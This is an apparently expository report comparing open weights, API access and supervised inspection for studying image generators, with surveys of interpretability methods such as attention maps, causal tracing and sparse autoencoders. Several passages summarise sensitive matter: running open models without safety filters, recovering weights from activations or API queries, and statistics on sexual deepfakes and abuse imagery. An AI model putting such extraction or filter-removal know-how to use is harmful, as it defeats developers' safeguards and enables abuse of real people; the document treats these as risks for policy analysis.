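Researchers could test the claim that open models can stand in for proprietary ones using only open models. They would choose two generators with different designs but similar training data, measure what an intervention does in one, and write down a prediction for the other before trying it. If such predictions failed about as often as guesses, the claim would be wrong for generators of those designs. If they succeeded across many pairs, a proprietary model would be an exception only if it were unusual in some relevant way.

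### Whether weights deliver what their advocates promise

A sceptic can also argue that if researchers with full access still disagree about what they find, a researcher without access has lost less than it seems. In the dispute over convergence, for example, everyone could run the models and read every activation, yet the conclusion changed with the number of neighbours and the size of the collection.

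Prakash and colleagues say that the internal mechanisms of diffusion models are poorly understood and that the methods for studying them are fragmented. In one demonstration, they trained an intervention to add glasses to pictures from SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL. For the lion Simba, it worked in the early blocks of the denoiser, while for the pirate Jack Sparrow it worked best in the late ones, and some prompts remained difficult. They tried only a few prompts, but a researcher who had studied only Simba might have wrongly concluded that the early blocks were the right place to add glasses for other characters too.

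This scepticism lowers the value of internal access, but it doesn't make pictures more informative about internals. It also undermines the claim that open models can stand in for closed ones, since an unreliable finding about an open model is no more reliable when applied to a closed one. Some of the most useful tests that need the weights, such as running the generator without its filters or fine-tuning it, don't require researchers to interpret activations, because they judge the results by looking at the pictures.

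A contest would test the sceptic's position directly. The organisers would hide faults in an open generator, then give one team its weights and another only API access, with the same time and money for both. If the team with the weights found no more faults than the other, the sceptic would have a strong case, at least for faults of that kind. If it found many that the other team missed, the sceptic would be wrong about those faults, even if nobody could fully explain how the model worked.

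## The case for closed weights with supervised inspection

In a contest of that kind, the team with the weights would not need its own copy. It could work on a computer the developer controls and take away only its results. People who hold the third view want this arrangement to be general policy. They think outside researchers should be able to examine a generator's internals, but the developer should not publish its weights. They agree with Casper and colleagues that pictures alone are too little evidence for many claims about a model's internals. They disagree with advocates of open weights about the consequences of releasing them, since anyone can then use the model for anything.

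### The developers' reasons

A developer can't take back weights once people have downloaded them. In a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency that had asked for views on open weights, OpenAI repeated its 2020 explanation for offering the language model GPT-3 only through an API. OpenAI said it could not predict how people would use the model, and it thought an API was safer because it could tighten access if harmful uses appeared. The 2020 explanation also gave a commercial reason, which was that selling access helped pay for OpenAI's research.

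OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), the company first gave access to a limited number of "trusted users", and after a month began to admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. Meanwhile it improved its text filters. Because every picture came from OpenAI's own servers, a better filter applied to all users at once.

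Safety filters are also lost when weights leave the company. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers that check prompts, and blocklists, all of which are separate from the generator. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) says more generally that a technically capable person with a model's weights can run it without its safety filters.

OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5 give some idea of how much the safety stack around the generator blocks. On prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images, the stack blocked 89.1% of Sunburst's cases. Another 10.4% ended in an acceptable picture, and 0.52% in a forbidden one that would have reached the user. These figures don't show what the generator would have drawn without the stack, because some blocks happen before it runs. But OpenAI warned that, without safeguards, the new version's realism could allow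 more convincing sexual and political deepfakes of real people.

Google withheld even a public demo of Imagen, its 2022 diffusion model. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) cited the risks of harassment and misinformation, and problems with the training data. Nearly half of the roughly 860 million picture-caption pairs came from LAION-400M, a public collection in which an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google's small assessments suggested that Imagen favoured lighter skin and Western gender stereotypes, but outsiders could not repeat these assessments. The researchers promised to look for a form of release that would balance outside auditing against the risks of open access.

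Developers also want to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 cites both competition and safety as reasons for giving no details of the architecture, model size or dataset construction (quoted in Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). But a company can keep its weights private and still describe its design. Google published the sizes of Imagen's three diffusion models (2 billion, 600 million and 400 million weights), the number of training steps and the main sources of data. Misuse is a much stronger reason to withhold weights than to withhold such descriptions, because nobody can generate images from a description without first paying to train a model. Bucknall and Trager see some risk in publishing even a model's size, however, because competitors may take it as a target.

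### Misuse of open image generators

The evidence of harm is strongest for sexual imagery. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child sexual abuse material, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 they thought most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. The charity reported in *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* that offenders could legally download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them.

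*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models on two public sites, each adapted to depict a particular person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of the variants, and many variants showed signs of being intended for making intimate images without consent. The variants were based on Stable Diffusion and Flux, both open-weight model families.

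Neither study measures how much of this harm would have happened without open weights. The first covers a single forum, and the second counts downloads, each of which may lead to no harmful pictures or to thousands. But they establish that people use open image models this way on a large scale and beyond any developer's control.

Closed weights don't prevent harmful images if the owner's filters are weak. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that the image tool of xAI's closed model Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group used a broad definition of "sexualised". xAI was able to restrict the tool, whereas the maker of an open model could not have restricted copies already on other people's computers. But xAI did so only after many of these images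 had been made.

The benefit of withholding weights also depends on what is already public. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, wrote in its *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) that comparable open models had followed all recent prominent closed ones. If so, withholding weights delays public access to similar capabilities. That delay may matter little for a generator no better than Qwen Image 2.1, which anyone can run at home, but it could matter more for one as far ahead as Sunburst appears to be, at least for realistic deepfakes.

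Before releasing the two language models described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, as an attacker might. It concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" threshold, and that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near the same level. A developer deciding whether to release an image generator could likewise test how capable of making sexual deepfakes it becomes after fine-tuning, and whether existing open models are already about as capable. The results would be better evidence than a general warning about misuse, particularly if someone other than the developer checked them.

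### Structured access

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) is the best-known statement of the idea that developers could restrict a model without making it wholly secret. Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. Anyone who has the model's file can copy, inspect and alter it, but people can also use the model, for example to draw a harbour, without ever seeing the file. A developer who hands over the file cannot permit only the good uses. Microsoft researchers once tried a compromise with DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive replies, by publishing the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Some users could not use it at all, while others found substitute code online and could use it without restriction.

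Structured access therefore lets people use a model without giving them a copy. The developer controls who may use it and for what, and prevents users from modifying or reproducing it to escape those controls. This definition includes GPT-3's commercial API. Shevlane suggested that the same arrangement could also let outsiders study a model's internals. A researcher would upload a program that analyses the model, and the developer would run it and return the results. Alternatively, approved researchers could get deeper access after agreeing not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. Shevlane left open how deep that access could go, including whether researchers could study single neurons or only whole layers.

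To find out what researchers need, Bucknall and Trager went through 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. They sorted the papers by field and by how the authors had reached the models they studied:

| Field | Authors' own organisation built the model | API only | Open weights | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of abilities and safety | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
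| Alignment with users' wishes | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Robustness to attack or unusual inputs | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

An API met many of the needs of people who evaluate model behaviour. Interviewees said there was still useful work to do using only inputs and outputs, although the cost of running enough queries could exceed an academic budget. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone, and researchers in that field said they needed to read and change a model's internals. Alignment research depended heavily on fine-tuning. The sample dates from April 2023, covers only language models, and leans towards a few AI companies because Bucknall and Trager began with those companies' publications. The lack of API-only papers also reflects what APIs offered at the time, so it doesn't prove that a better interface would fail.

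Bucknall and Trager also found that missing information could invalidate a study that otherwise needed only outputs. In one case, an author tried to explain a language model's odd behaviour by a kind of training based on human feedback. After publication, the author learned from several sources that the model had never been trained that way, so the explanation was wrong. A researcher who attributes a generator's repetitive bicycles to its training objective runs the same risk.

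The research API that Bucknall and Trager recommended would offer more information about models and more ways to fine-tune them, among other things. It would not let researchers inspect or modify weights or activations, because Bucknall and Trager considered these too sensitive and the methods that use them too immature. A researcher could use such an API to fine-tune a closed generator on a few of Orla Venn's harbour images and see how quickly her style appeared, but could not search the model's activations for her name. Full supervised inspection would require more access than even this early, sympathetic proposal recommended.

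### Who chooses the examiner

Advocates of open weights object that supervised access lets the company admit researchers it likes and turn down questions it fears. Venn, for example, would want to know whether a generator was trained on her paintings, but a company facing a copyright claim has an obvious reason to reject the question. Bucknall and Trager expect legal worries to hinder sharing information about training data.

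Casper and colleagues, who favour supervised methods of access, acknowledge that developers have strong reasons to limit what auditors can see unless the law requires otherwise. There is also evidence that access affects which research gets done. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees, all academics, said that lacking a suitable model could decide whether they pursued a project at all. This shows that some questions go unstudied, but not that companies pick lenient examiners. To show favouritism, researchers would need a record of which applications companies refused and why.

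Shevlane answers that structured access need not leave the decisions with the developer. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, he noted that OpenAI itself decided which uses of GPT-3 to permit, and suggested that a neutral third party could make those decisions instead. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently mediated programme for researchers, and Bucknall and Trager suggest a board separate from the company's own research. These proposals meet the objection only if the outside body can overrule the company and can admit researchers hostile to the company.

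Shevlane also disputes that open release spreads power, arguing that it gives every user the freedom to run the model but no say over how others use it. Venn would gain little influence from the public release of a generator that imitates her, and she might prefer a body that could order an inspection on her behalf.

His reply doesn't address replication. Critics of the Platonic representation hypothesis could test it on larger collections because they had the models. Under supervised access, a second team would also have to apply for permission, perhaps to a company that liked the first team's result. Bucknall and Trager add that researchers given sensitive information might be unable to publish results that depend on it. An independent board could guarantee access for replications and the right to publish, neither of which is guaranteed when access is at the company's discretion.

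### Whether inspection gives the model away

Advocates of secrecy have the opposite worry, that a researcher who can read enough internal values can work out the weights. For a simple layer this takes only school algebra. Suppose the layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $y = Wx$. A researcher who records the inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the outputs as the columns of $Y$ has

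$$Y = WX, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = YX^{-1}$$

once $X$ has as many independent columns as the layer has inputs. The denoiser in the first versions of Stable Diffusion works on a grid of 4,096 positions, so a single picture supplies thousands of such pairs for some layers. Real networks complicate the calculation, but Bucknall and Trager judge that someone with comprehensive access to activations could recover the weights approximately "without significant difficulty".

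In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary queries to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI language models for under $20. Their method did not recover the other layers, and it used information about token probabilities, which an API that returns only pictures doesn't provide.

The risk of theft depends on how much information leaves the developer's systems. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of weights would pose little risk, but that certain combinations of weights and activations might allow reconstruction. If the developer runs the researcher's program and returns only yes-or-no answers, 10,000 answers carry at most 10,000 bits, while a model with 5.6 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains about 90 billion bits. A dishonest researcher could still write a program that hides weights in long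 results, so the developer would have to limit their size or check the code. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, proposes managing the risk of intellectual property theft by matching safeguards to the kind of access. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may pose the greater risk of leaking know-how, since rivals regularly try to hire them.

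Design secrets are harder to protect than weights. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought researchers could map what happens inside a model without seeing the exact numbers, but another replied that any such arrangement would reveal much of the architecture. Some claims about a model's internals cannot be published without revealing part of its design. If a researcher publishes the finding that a painter's style enters a closed generator through cross-attention in its middle layers, competitors learn that the generator has cross-attention. The developer can have the finding delivered in confidence to a regulator, but the public cannot check the claim unless that part of the design is disclosed.

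## What weights access has revealed about open diffusion models

Anyone with an open model's weights can test a claim such as "this painter's style enters through the middle layers". Some researchers record which words in the prompt each part of a picture draws on. Others overwrite activations while the model is generating a picture and observe how the picture changes, or train a second network to break activations up into features that people may be able to name.

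### Maps of where a word acts

*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) examines which parts of a picture each word of the prompt influences in Stable Diffusion 2.0. It notes that the owners of DALL-E 2 and Imagen had prevented this kind of analysis by restricting access to their models.

Their raw material was the attention values $a_{ij}$ between grid positions and words. A single picture produces a huge number of them. Stable Diffusion's denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid in stages and then expands it again, so its layers work at several sizes. Each cross-attention layer also does its calculation several times in parallel with different weights, and researchers call each parallel copy a head. Tang and colleagues enlarged all the maps for a word to the size of the picture and added them up:

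$$D_j(x,y) = \sum_{t,\,l,\,h} \tilde{a}_j^{(t,l,h)}(x,y)$$

Here $\tilde{a}_j^{(t,l,h)}$ is the enlarged map for word $j$ at step $t$, layer $l$ and head $h$, and the total $D_j$ is a heat map for the word. Keeping only the pixels where $D_j$ reached a set fraction of its highest value turned the heat map into an outline.

An accurate map for the word "bicycle" should match the outline of the bicycle in the picture. To test this, the researchers generated 100 pictures from ordinary captions and marked the objects by hand. They scored each map's outline by dividing the area it shared with the marked object by the total area the two covered. With the cut-off at 0.4 of the maximum, the average score was 60.7%, compared with 21.1% for marking the whole picture as the object. When they swapped nouns at random to describe scenes that were probably absent from the model's training data, the score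 was 58.3%. Human raters judged the maps for verbs and adjectives to be about "good", and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

The maps also suggested why Stable Diffusion, given a prompt such as "a giraffe and a zebra", often drew only one of the animals. In 1,000 prompts that named two things, both appeared 52% of the time when the things were of the same kind and 61% of the time when they weren't. Anyone with API access could have measured those rates. The maps also showed that the outlines for the two words overlapped by 46.7% for related pairs and 22.9% for unrelated ones, and that pictures with a large overlap rarely contained both things. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model entangles similar objects. But the overlap could also be a result of the omission, because when only one animal appears, the outlines for both words may fall on it.

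That ambiguity affects attention maps in general. A word with a large $a_{ij}$ contributes little if its value vector $v_j$ is small. The text encoder has also mixed information between words by this stage, so the vector for "bicycle" may already contain some information about "red". A map that matches the bicycle therefore shows that the word is associated with that location, but not that the word caused the bicycle to appear there.

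Tang and colleagues came closest to a causal test with adjectives. In the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the attention map for "rusty" spread well beyond the shovel. They held the attention maps fixed and changed the adjective to "metallic" and then "wooden". The shed turned grey and then wooden along with the shovel, as the spread of the map would predict. They described three such cases, enough to show that a map can predict an effect but not how often it does.

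*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes cross-attention maps as still a common tool for interpreting and editing images. It tracks the maps from step to step instead of summing them over all steps. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) argues against summing the maps over all heads, because some heads respond much more than others to a given concept.

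FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. In many of its layers, the prompt's words and patches of the picture go through one shared attention operation, which updates both. Researchers can still measure how strongly words and patches attend to one another, but only for words in the prompt. If a harbour prompt doesn't mention the cranes in the picture, adding "crane" to locate them changes the picture.

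Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, found a way around this. They turn "crane" into a vector with the model's own text encoder and send it through the layers beside the prompt, using the weights that process prompt words. At each layer this concept vector draws on the picture's patches and on any other concept vectors. The patches and the prompt ignore it, so the picture stays the same. If $o_i$ is what the attention operation outputs for patch $i$, and $o_c$ is what it outputs for concept $c$, the map for the concept is

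$$\phi_{ic} = \frac{\exp(o_i \cdot o_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(o_i \cdot o_{c'})}$$

where the sum runs over all the concepts the researcher has supplied. The final map is an average over several layers.

To test it, they took 4,276 photographs, each showing mainly one object, added noise to them and ran them through a fast version of FLUX.1. They supplied the name of the object and a few background concepts such as "grass" and "sky". On the same kind of overlap score, the new maps reached 71.0%, against 59.9% for ordinary attention maps from the same model and 64.6% for Tang and colleagues' method on SDXL. The gaps were wider on photographs with several kinds of object, where the new maps scored 51.4%, ordinary attention maps 27.0% and Tang and colleagues' method 11.0%.

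These results are good evidence that FLUX.1's activations separate a dog from the grass around it. They are weaker evidence of how the model makes pictures, because the test used photographs the model had not generated. Helbling and colleagues also built the method so that the concept vector cannot influence the picture. Their maps therefore show what information someone could read from the activations, but not whether the model uses it the same way.

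An API does not expose the attention values and attention outputs that these two methods need. A researcher could use a separate program to outline the bicycle in a picture from ChatGPT Images, but that outline would describe only the finished picture.

### Overwriting activations

A researcher has to interfere with a layer to find out whether it matters to the picture. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted causal tracing from work on language models. The method compares three runs of one prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh".

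In the clean run, Stable Diffusion generates the picture as usual and the program saves the activations. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vector for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, except that at every denoising step the program copies in one layer's activations from the clean run. If the style comes back, that layer's activations were enough to restore it.

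CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions, scores how well each picture fits the original caption. If $s$ is that score, the effect of layer $l$ is

$$\text{effect}(l) = \left|\, s(\text{restored at } l) - s(\text{corrupted}) \,\right|$$

Basu and colleagues measured this effect for 70 of the denoiser's layers and for the text encoder's layers. Their captions included 560 about style, 560 about colour, 168 about objects and others about actions.

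Restoring the text encoder's first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject's name was enough to bring back all four kinds of content. This layer combines information across the prompt's words. In the denoiser, the effects were scattered and depended on the kind of content. Restoring its first self-attention layer brought back style but not objects, colours or actions, and restoring a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network brought back only actions. Most of the other effects came from self-attention layers and from residual blocks, which process the grid without using the words. Basu and colleagues were surprised that cross-attention mattered so little. Their result suggests that a map of cross-attention does not show everything that shapes a picture.

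They then used the location in the text encoder to edit the model. For prompts about the president of the United States, they altered one weight matrix in that layer so that the model would generate images of Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump. The average CLIP score for a caption naming Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and for one naming Biden it rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Similar edits to the encoder's other self-attention layers did not change its images, so in this model the tracing had found a place where an edit would work.

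Only some models have this single decisive location. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on SDXL and DeepFloyd, another open diffusion model, and found no such location in the text encoders of either. About 5% of the layers in SDXL's denoiser had a causal effect, and no layer in DeepFloyd's denoiser had a strong one. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use one CLIP encoder, SDXL uses two, and DeepFloyd uses T5, which was trained only on text. Basu and colleagues concluded that a single decisive location occurs only when a model uses one CLIP encoder alone.

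They replaced the tracing with a different intervention. Most cross-attention layers receive the full prompt, "a house in the style of Van Gogh", but a few adjacent ones receive "a house in the style of a painting". If the Van Gogh style disappears, those few layers control it. The program tries every group of adjacent layers at each of several sizes to find the smallest group that works. The table gives the first layer of each group.

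| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | Varies with the prompt | Varies with the prompt | Varies with the prompt |

"Layer 6 controls facts" is a fair summary of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it is false for DeepFloyd. In DeepFloyd, the layers that controlled who appeared as "the British monarch" started at layer 6, while those for "the president of the United States" started at layer 12.

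Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, one made with the substituted prompt and one without, and confirmed the intended change in 92.6% of cases. The search was bound to succeed with enough layers, because giving the second prompt to every layer is the same as typing a different prompt. But the number needed was notably small. Two layers were enough in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and three to five of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough in SDXL.

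Basu and colleagues offered a partial explanation for the differences. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 have similar denoisers and learned from similar amounts of data, but they use different text encoders, which may affect where the denoiser stores what it has learned. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures from the closed generator Midjourney, stores knowledge in the same locations as the original. The researchers took this as a sign that architecture matters more than the details of the training data. But OpenJourney also inherited the original's weights, so the match may show only that fine-tuning changed those layers little. Separating the two explanations would require training the same architecture from scratch on different data.

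The 2023 and 2024 results on cross-attention in Stable Diffusion 1.5 seem to conflict, but both can be true because the studies used different interventions. In the 2023 study, restoring a single cross-attention layer usually failed to bring the content back. In the 2024 study, changing the text input to two such layers removed it. A layer can be unable to restore Van Gogh's style on its own and still be needed to produce it. Anyone who reports where a model "stores" a style should therefore say which intervention they used.

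Finding the controlling layers also doesn't guarantee that a researcher can edit the model there. Basu and colleagues located such layers in DeepFloyd for individual prompts, but their edits had little effect. The edit changes how those layers treat the last token of the subject's name. In a CLIP encoder, each token draws only on the ones before it, so the last token of the name gathers most of the information about the subject. In DeepFloyd's T5 encoder, tokens also draw on the ones after them, so later tokens hold some of that information and the edit misses it. Among the models where the edits worked, removing a style had a smaller effect in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 than in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Researchers have since used this kind of work to build methods for erasing concepts, and those methods face the same difficulty.

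API users can carry out only the first half of these experiments. They can misspell "Van Gogh" or replace it with "a painting" and compare the pictures, but the change reaches every layer at once. To connect an effect to a particular layer, they would need to save activations and write them back, which an API does not allow.

### Pictures from inside the text encoder

Causal tracing reduces the effect of a layer to a score. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, made pictures from the layers instead. Normally the denoiser receives the output of the text encoder's last layer. Toker and colleagues stopped the encoder early, at layer $l$, and gave the denoiser what it had computed so far:

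$$I_l = \text{Diff}(\text{ln}(h^l))$$

Here $h^l$ is the set of vectors after layer $l$, $\text{ln}$ is the rescaling that the encoder normally applies at the end, and $\text{Diff}$ is the rest of the generator. The method needs no extra training. The paper applied it to every fourth layer of the encoders in DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion 2.1, which have about 24 layers each. People and GPT-4V then answered some 66,000 questions about the resulting pictures.

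In DeepFloyd, prompts for a single object produced correct pictures starting somewhere between layers 4 and 16. Prompts that added a colour needed layers 16 to 20, and prompts for two coloured objects needed layers 20 to 24. With "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, and layer 20 gave a cake with clouds for frosting. Only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. Animals that people look up often on Wikipedia, such as kangaroos, appeared as early as layer 8, while rarer ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly needed the top layers.

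The two encoders, CLIP and T5, also built up their scenes in different orders. Toker and colleagues used captions with two nouns, one grammatically dependent on the other. In DeepFloyd, which uses T5, the grammatically higher noun appeared first in the pictures for about 51% of captions, wherever it stood in the sentence, and the other noun appeared first for about 35%. In Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP, the noun that came first in the sentence tended to appear first, whatever its grammatical role. This difference fits with Basu and colleagues' finding that a location in one encoder can be missing from the other.

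The denoiser learned to use only the last layer's output, so a picture generated from layer 8 may not show what that layer contains. If the picture has no dik-dik, the information may be absent from the layer or present in a form that the denoiser can't use. Toker and colleagues also based their main results on prompts for which the final picture was correct, so the progression they report from simple objects to full scenes describes only successful generations.

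Their account of a gradual process differs from that of Basu and colleagues, who found a single decisive layer in the text encoder of early Stable Diffusion. Both can be right if information about a name has to enter at that early layer and later layers continue to develop it.

An outsider can't run a similar experiment through an API, because the partly processed prompt stays on the server. The partial images that OpenAI's API can stream are no substitute. They are previews of an unfinished image, whereas Diffusion Lens generates a finished image from a partly processed prompt.

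### Sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far start from a word or concept the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder starts from the model's activations and produces a list of features, which the researcher then tries to interpret. Single activations are usually hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. The autoencoder approximates the activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list.

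For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes a feature vector $h$, and the decoder uses $h$ to rebuild an approximation of $x$:

$$h = S(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $S$ sets most entries of $h$ to zero, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to make the loss as small as possible:

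$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers treat it as one feature.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and its autoencoder has three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Someone has labelled the features "water", "masts" and "dusk" after looking at the pictures that activate each most strongly. The encoder scores each feature by taking the dot product of its direction with $x$, and $S$ keeps only the highest score. We leave out the constants. For $x = (3, 4)$, the scores are 3, 4 and $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$. The encoder keeps "dusk" at strength 5, the decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, and the loss is 0. For $x = (3, 1)$, the scores are 3, 1 and 2.6. The encoder keeps "water", the decoder returns $(3, 0)$, and the loss is 1.

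The researcher still has to check the label. Steering the model tests whether a feature has the causal effect its label implies. If the third feature represents dusk, adding its direction to the activations while the model generates an image of a midday harbour should darken the sky.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of SDXL Turbo and tested the features by steering. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* that Surkov's team also generated pictures guided by features alone. This is much stronger evidence than a list of plausible labels, because a label can seem right even when the feature does nothing.

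When Shabalin and colleagues moved to FLUX.1, which has 12 billion weights, the standard recipe left more than 99% of the features dead, meaning that they almost never became active. The autoencoder still accounted for over 60% of the variation in the activations. So many features were dead because most of the variation in FLUX.1's activations lies along a few dozen directions, and the surviving features were concentrated along those directions. After the researchers rescaled the activations so that all directions varied equally, fewer than 30% of the features were dead.

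Shabalin and colleagues labelled the features automatically. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote an explanation of each feature from pictures with the active areas painted blue, then classified further pictures by whether they fitted that explanation. Features from the autoencoder did better on this test than the diffusion model's own neurons. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure may favour simple properties such as colour.

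Steering with features worked, but only within limits. A feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "a cartoon" but not for "a person". A researcher who had tried only the second prompt might have concluded that the feature had nothing to do with anime. Subtracting a feature could remove only small details.

The autoencoder scored about the same on the automatic test as another method, which builds its list of features out of actual activation vectors from the data. But the autoencoder's features tended to stand for objects such as hats and faces, while the other method's tended to stand for colours, textures and regions. Since both methods described the same model, a claim that FLUX.1 "has a feature for hats" is partly a claim about the method that produced the list.

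### Features across denoising steps

Each denoising step in a diffusion model produces new activations. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) wanted features that show when something enters a picture. An autoencoder trained on the whole sequence of activations has trouble finding them because much of what is present at one step carries over from the step before. A boat that appears early is still present in later steps, so the features are spread over the whole run.

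Their solution was to remove whatever the previous step predicts. They took six points from each 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5. If $a_i$ is the vector of activations at point $i$, they fitted a matrix $W_i$ and a constant $b_i$ to predict it from the one before, and kept the remainder:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Researchers trained one autoencoder on the first activation vector followed by the five remainders, and another on the six original vectors for comparison. The 50,000 training pictures yielded 3.2 million sequences, one for each of the 64 positions in each picture.

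Of the features from the remainders, 64% concentrated at least three-fifths of their change in a single interval between points, compared with 4% of those from the original vectors. But this measure uses the same fitted predictions as the training did, which may favour the new method. When Yeung and colleagues left the predictions out of the measure, the gap narrowed to 59% versus 37%.

A second test didn't depend on that measure. The researchers started a picture with one prompt, say for a cat, and switched to another, say for a tiger, at one of four points. They trained a classifier to identify when the switch happened from the difference between the resulting features and those from a run without the switch. It was right 45% of the time with the new features and 31% with the others, where guessing would give 25%. After the researchers removed differences in the overall size of the change,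 the figures were 54% and 27%. The same classifier reached 60% when it worked directly from the activations, so even the better autoencoder lost some of the information about timing.

The new features accounted for less of the variation in the original activations than the comparison features did (47% versus 58%). Yeung and colleagues show that training on the remainders amounts to training on the original activations with a different definition of error. The toy autoencoder illustrates how changing that definition can produce a different description of the same activations. For $x = (3, 1)$, "water" was the best single feature, with a loss of 1, while "masts" would have returned $(0, 1)$ with a loss of 9. If errors in the second number count ten times as much, the loss for "water" rises to 10 and the loss for "masts" stays at 9, so training would favour "masts".

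Yeung and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each design and studied a single layer of the model. They write that their method can show when and where a feature changes, but that the feature's meaning and causal role remain open questions.

An investigator with the weights who searched a generator's features for Orla Venn's style would run into these limits. An autoencoder could easily miss her style if it failed to capture half the variation in the activations, or if its own training included none of her harbour pictures.

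An investigator who sent 50,000 prompts through an API would get back 50,000 images but no activations. Without them, the investigator could not train an autoencoder or steer the model's activations.

### Tools and their dependence on architecture

Tools for studying image generators are less developed than those for language models, which include mature software libraries that work across many models. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to the structure of diffusion systems. Researchers can intervene at different places in the text encoder, the denoiser and the decoder, and they can intervene in the denoiser at every step. Basu and colleagues traced 70 denoiser layers in Stable Diffusion, which gives 3,500 combinations of layer and step in a 50-step run. Most published tools cover one part of this work. In Prakash and colleagues' own comparison of nine functions, the software for Tang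 and colleagues' maps provides only attention maps.

DreamReader, a toolkit from Prakash and colleagues, lets researchers find influential layers, steer activations, connect parts of different models and train sparse autoencoders in one framework. A configuration file specifies each experiment, and the software logs the model version, random seeds and exact intervention so that another team can repeat the work. This matters because changing the layer or prompt can reverse a result. At its release in 2026, DreamReader didn't support FLUX-type models, though Prakash and colleagues plan to add them. They also warn that the features such tools find may not capture the causal structure of a model's behaviour, and they advise against making high-stakes deployment decisions on this evidence alone.

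The methods also depend on architecture. Tang and colleagues' maps need separate cross-attention layers, ConceptAttention needs the shared attention of a diffusion transformer, and Basu and colleagues' first editing method needs a single CLIP encoder. Sparse autoencoders can in principle work on any network's activations, but FLUX.1 required a correction that the standard recipe didn't include. Someone who obtained a closed generator's weights would have to learn how it was built to know which of these methods could be used, and might have to adapt them before getting any result. All the experiments described here used models from 2024 or earlier, so researchers would need to repeat the work on even the newest open generators, such as FLUX 3 Image Klein and Qwen Image 2.1, before assuming that the same layers do the same things.

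## What prompts and pictures alone can establish

Researchers can run real experiments with only an API key, but what they can establish depends on how many pictures they collect and how much of the system between the prompt and the picture stays hidden.

### Changing one part of a prompt

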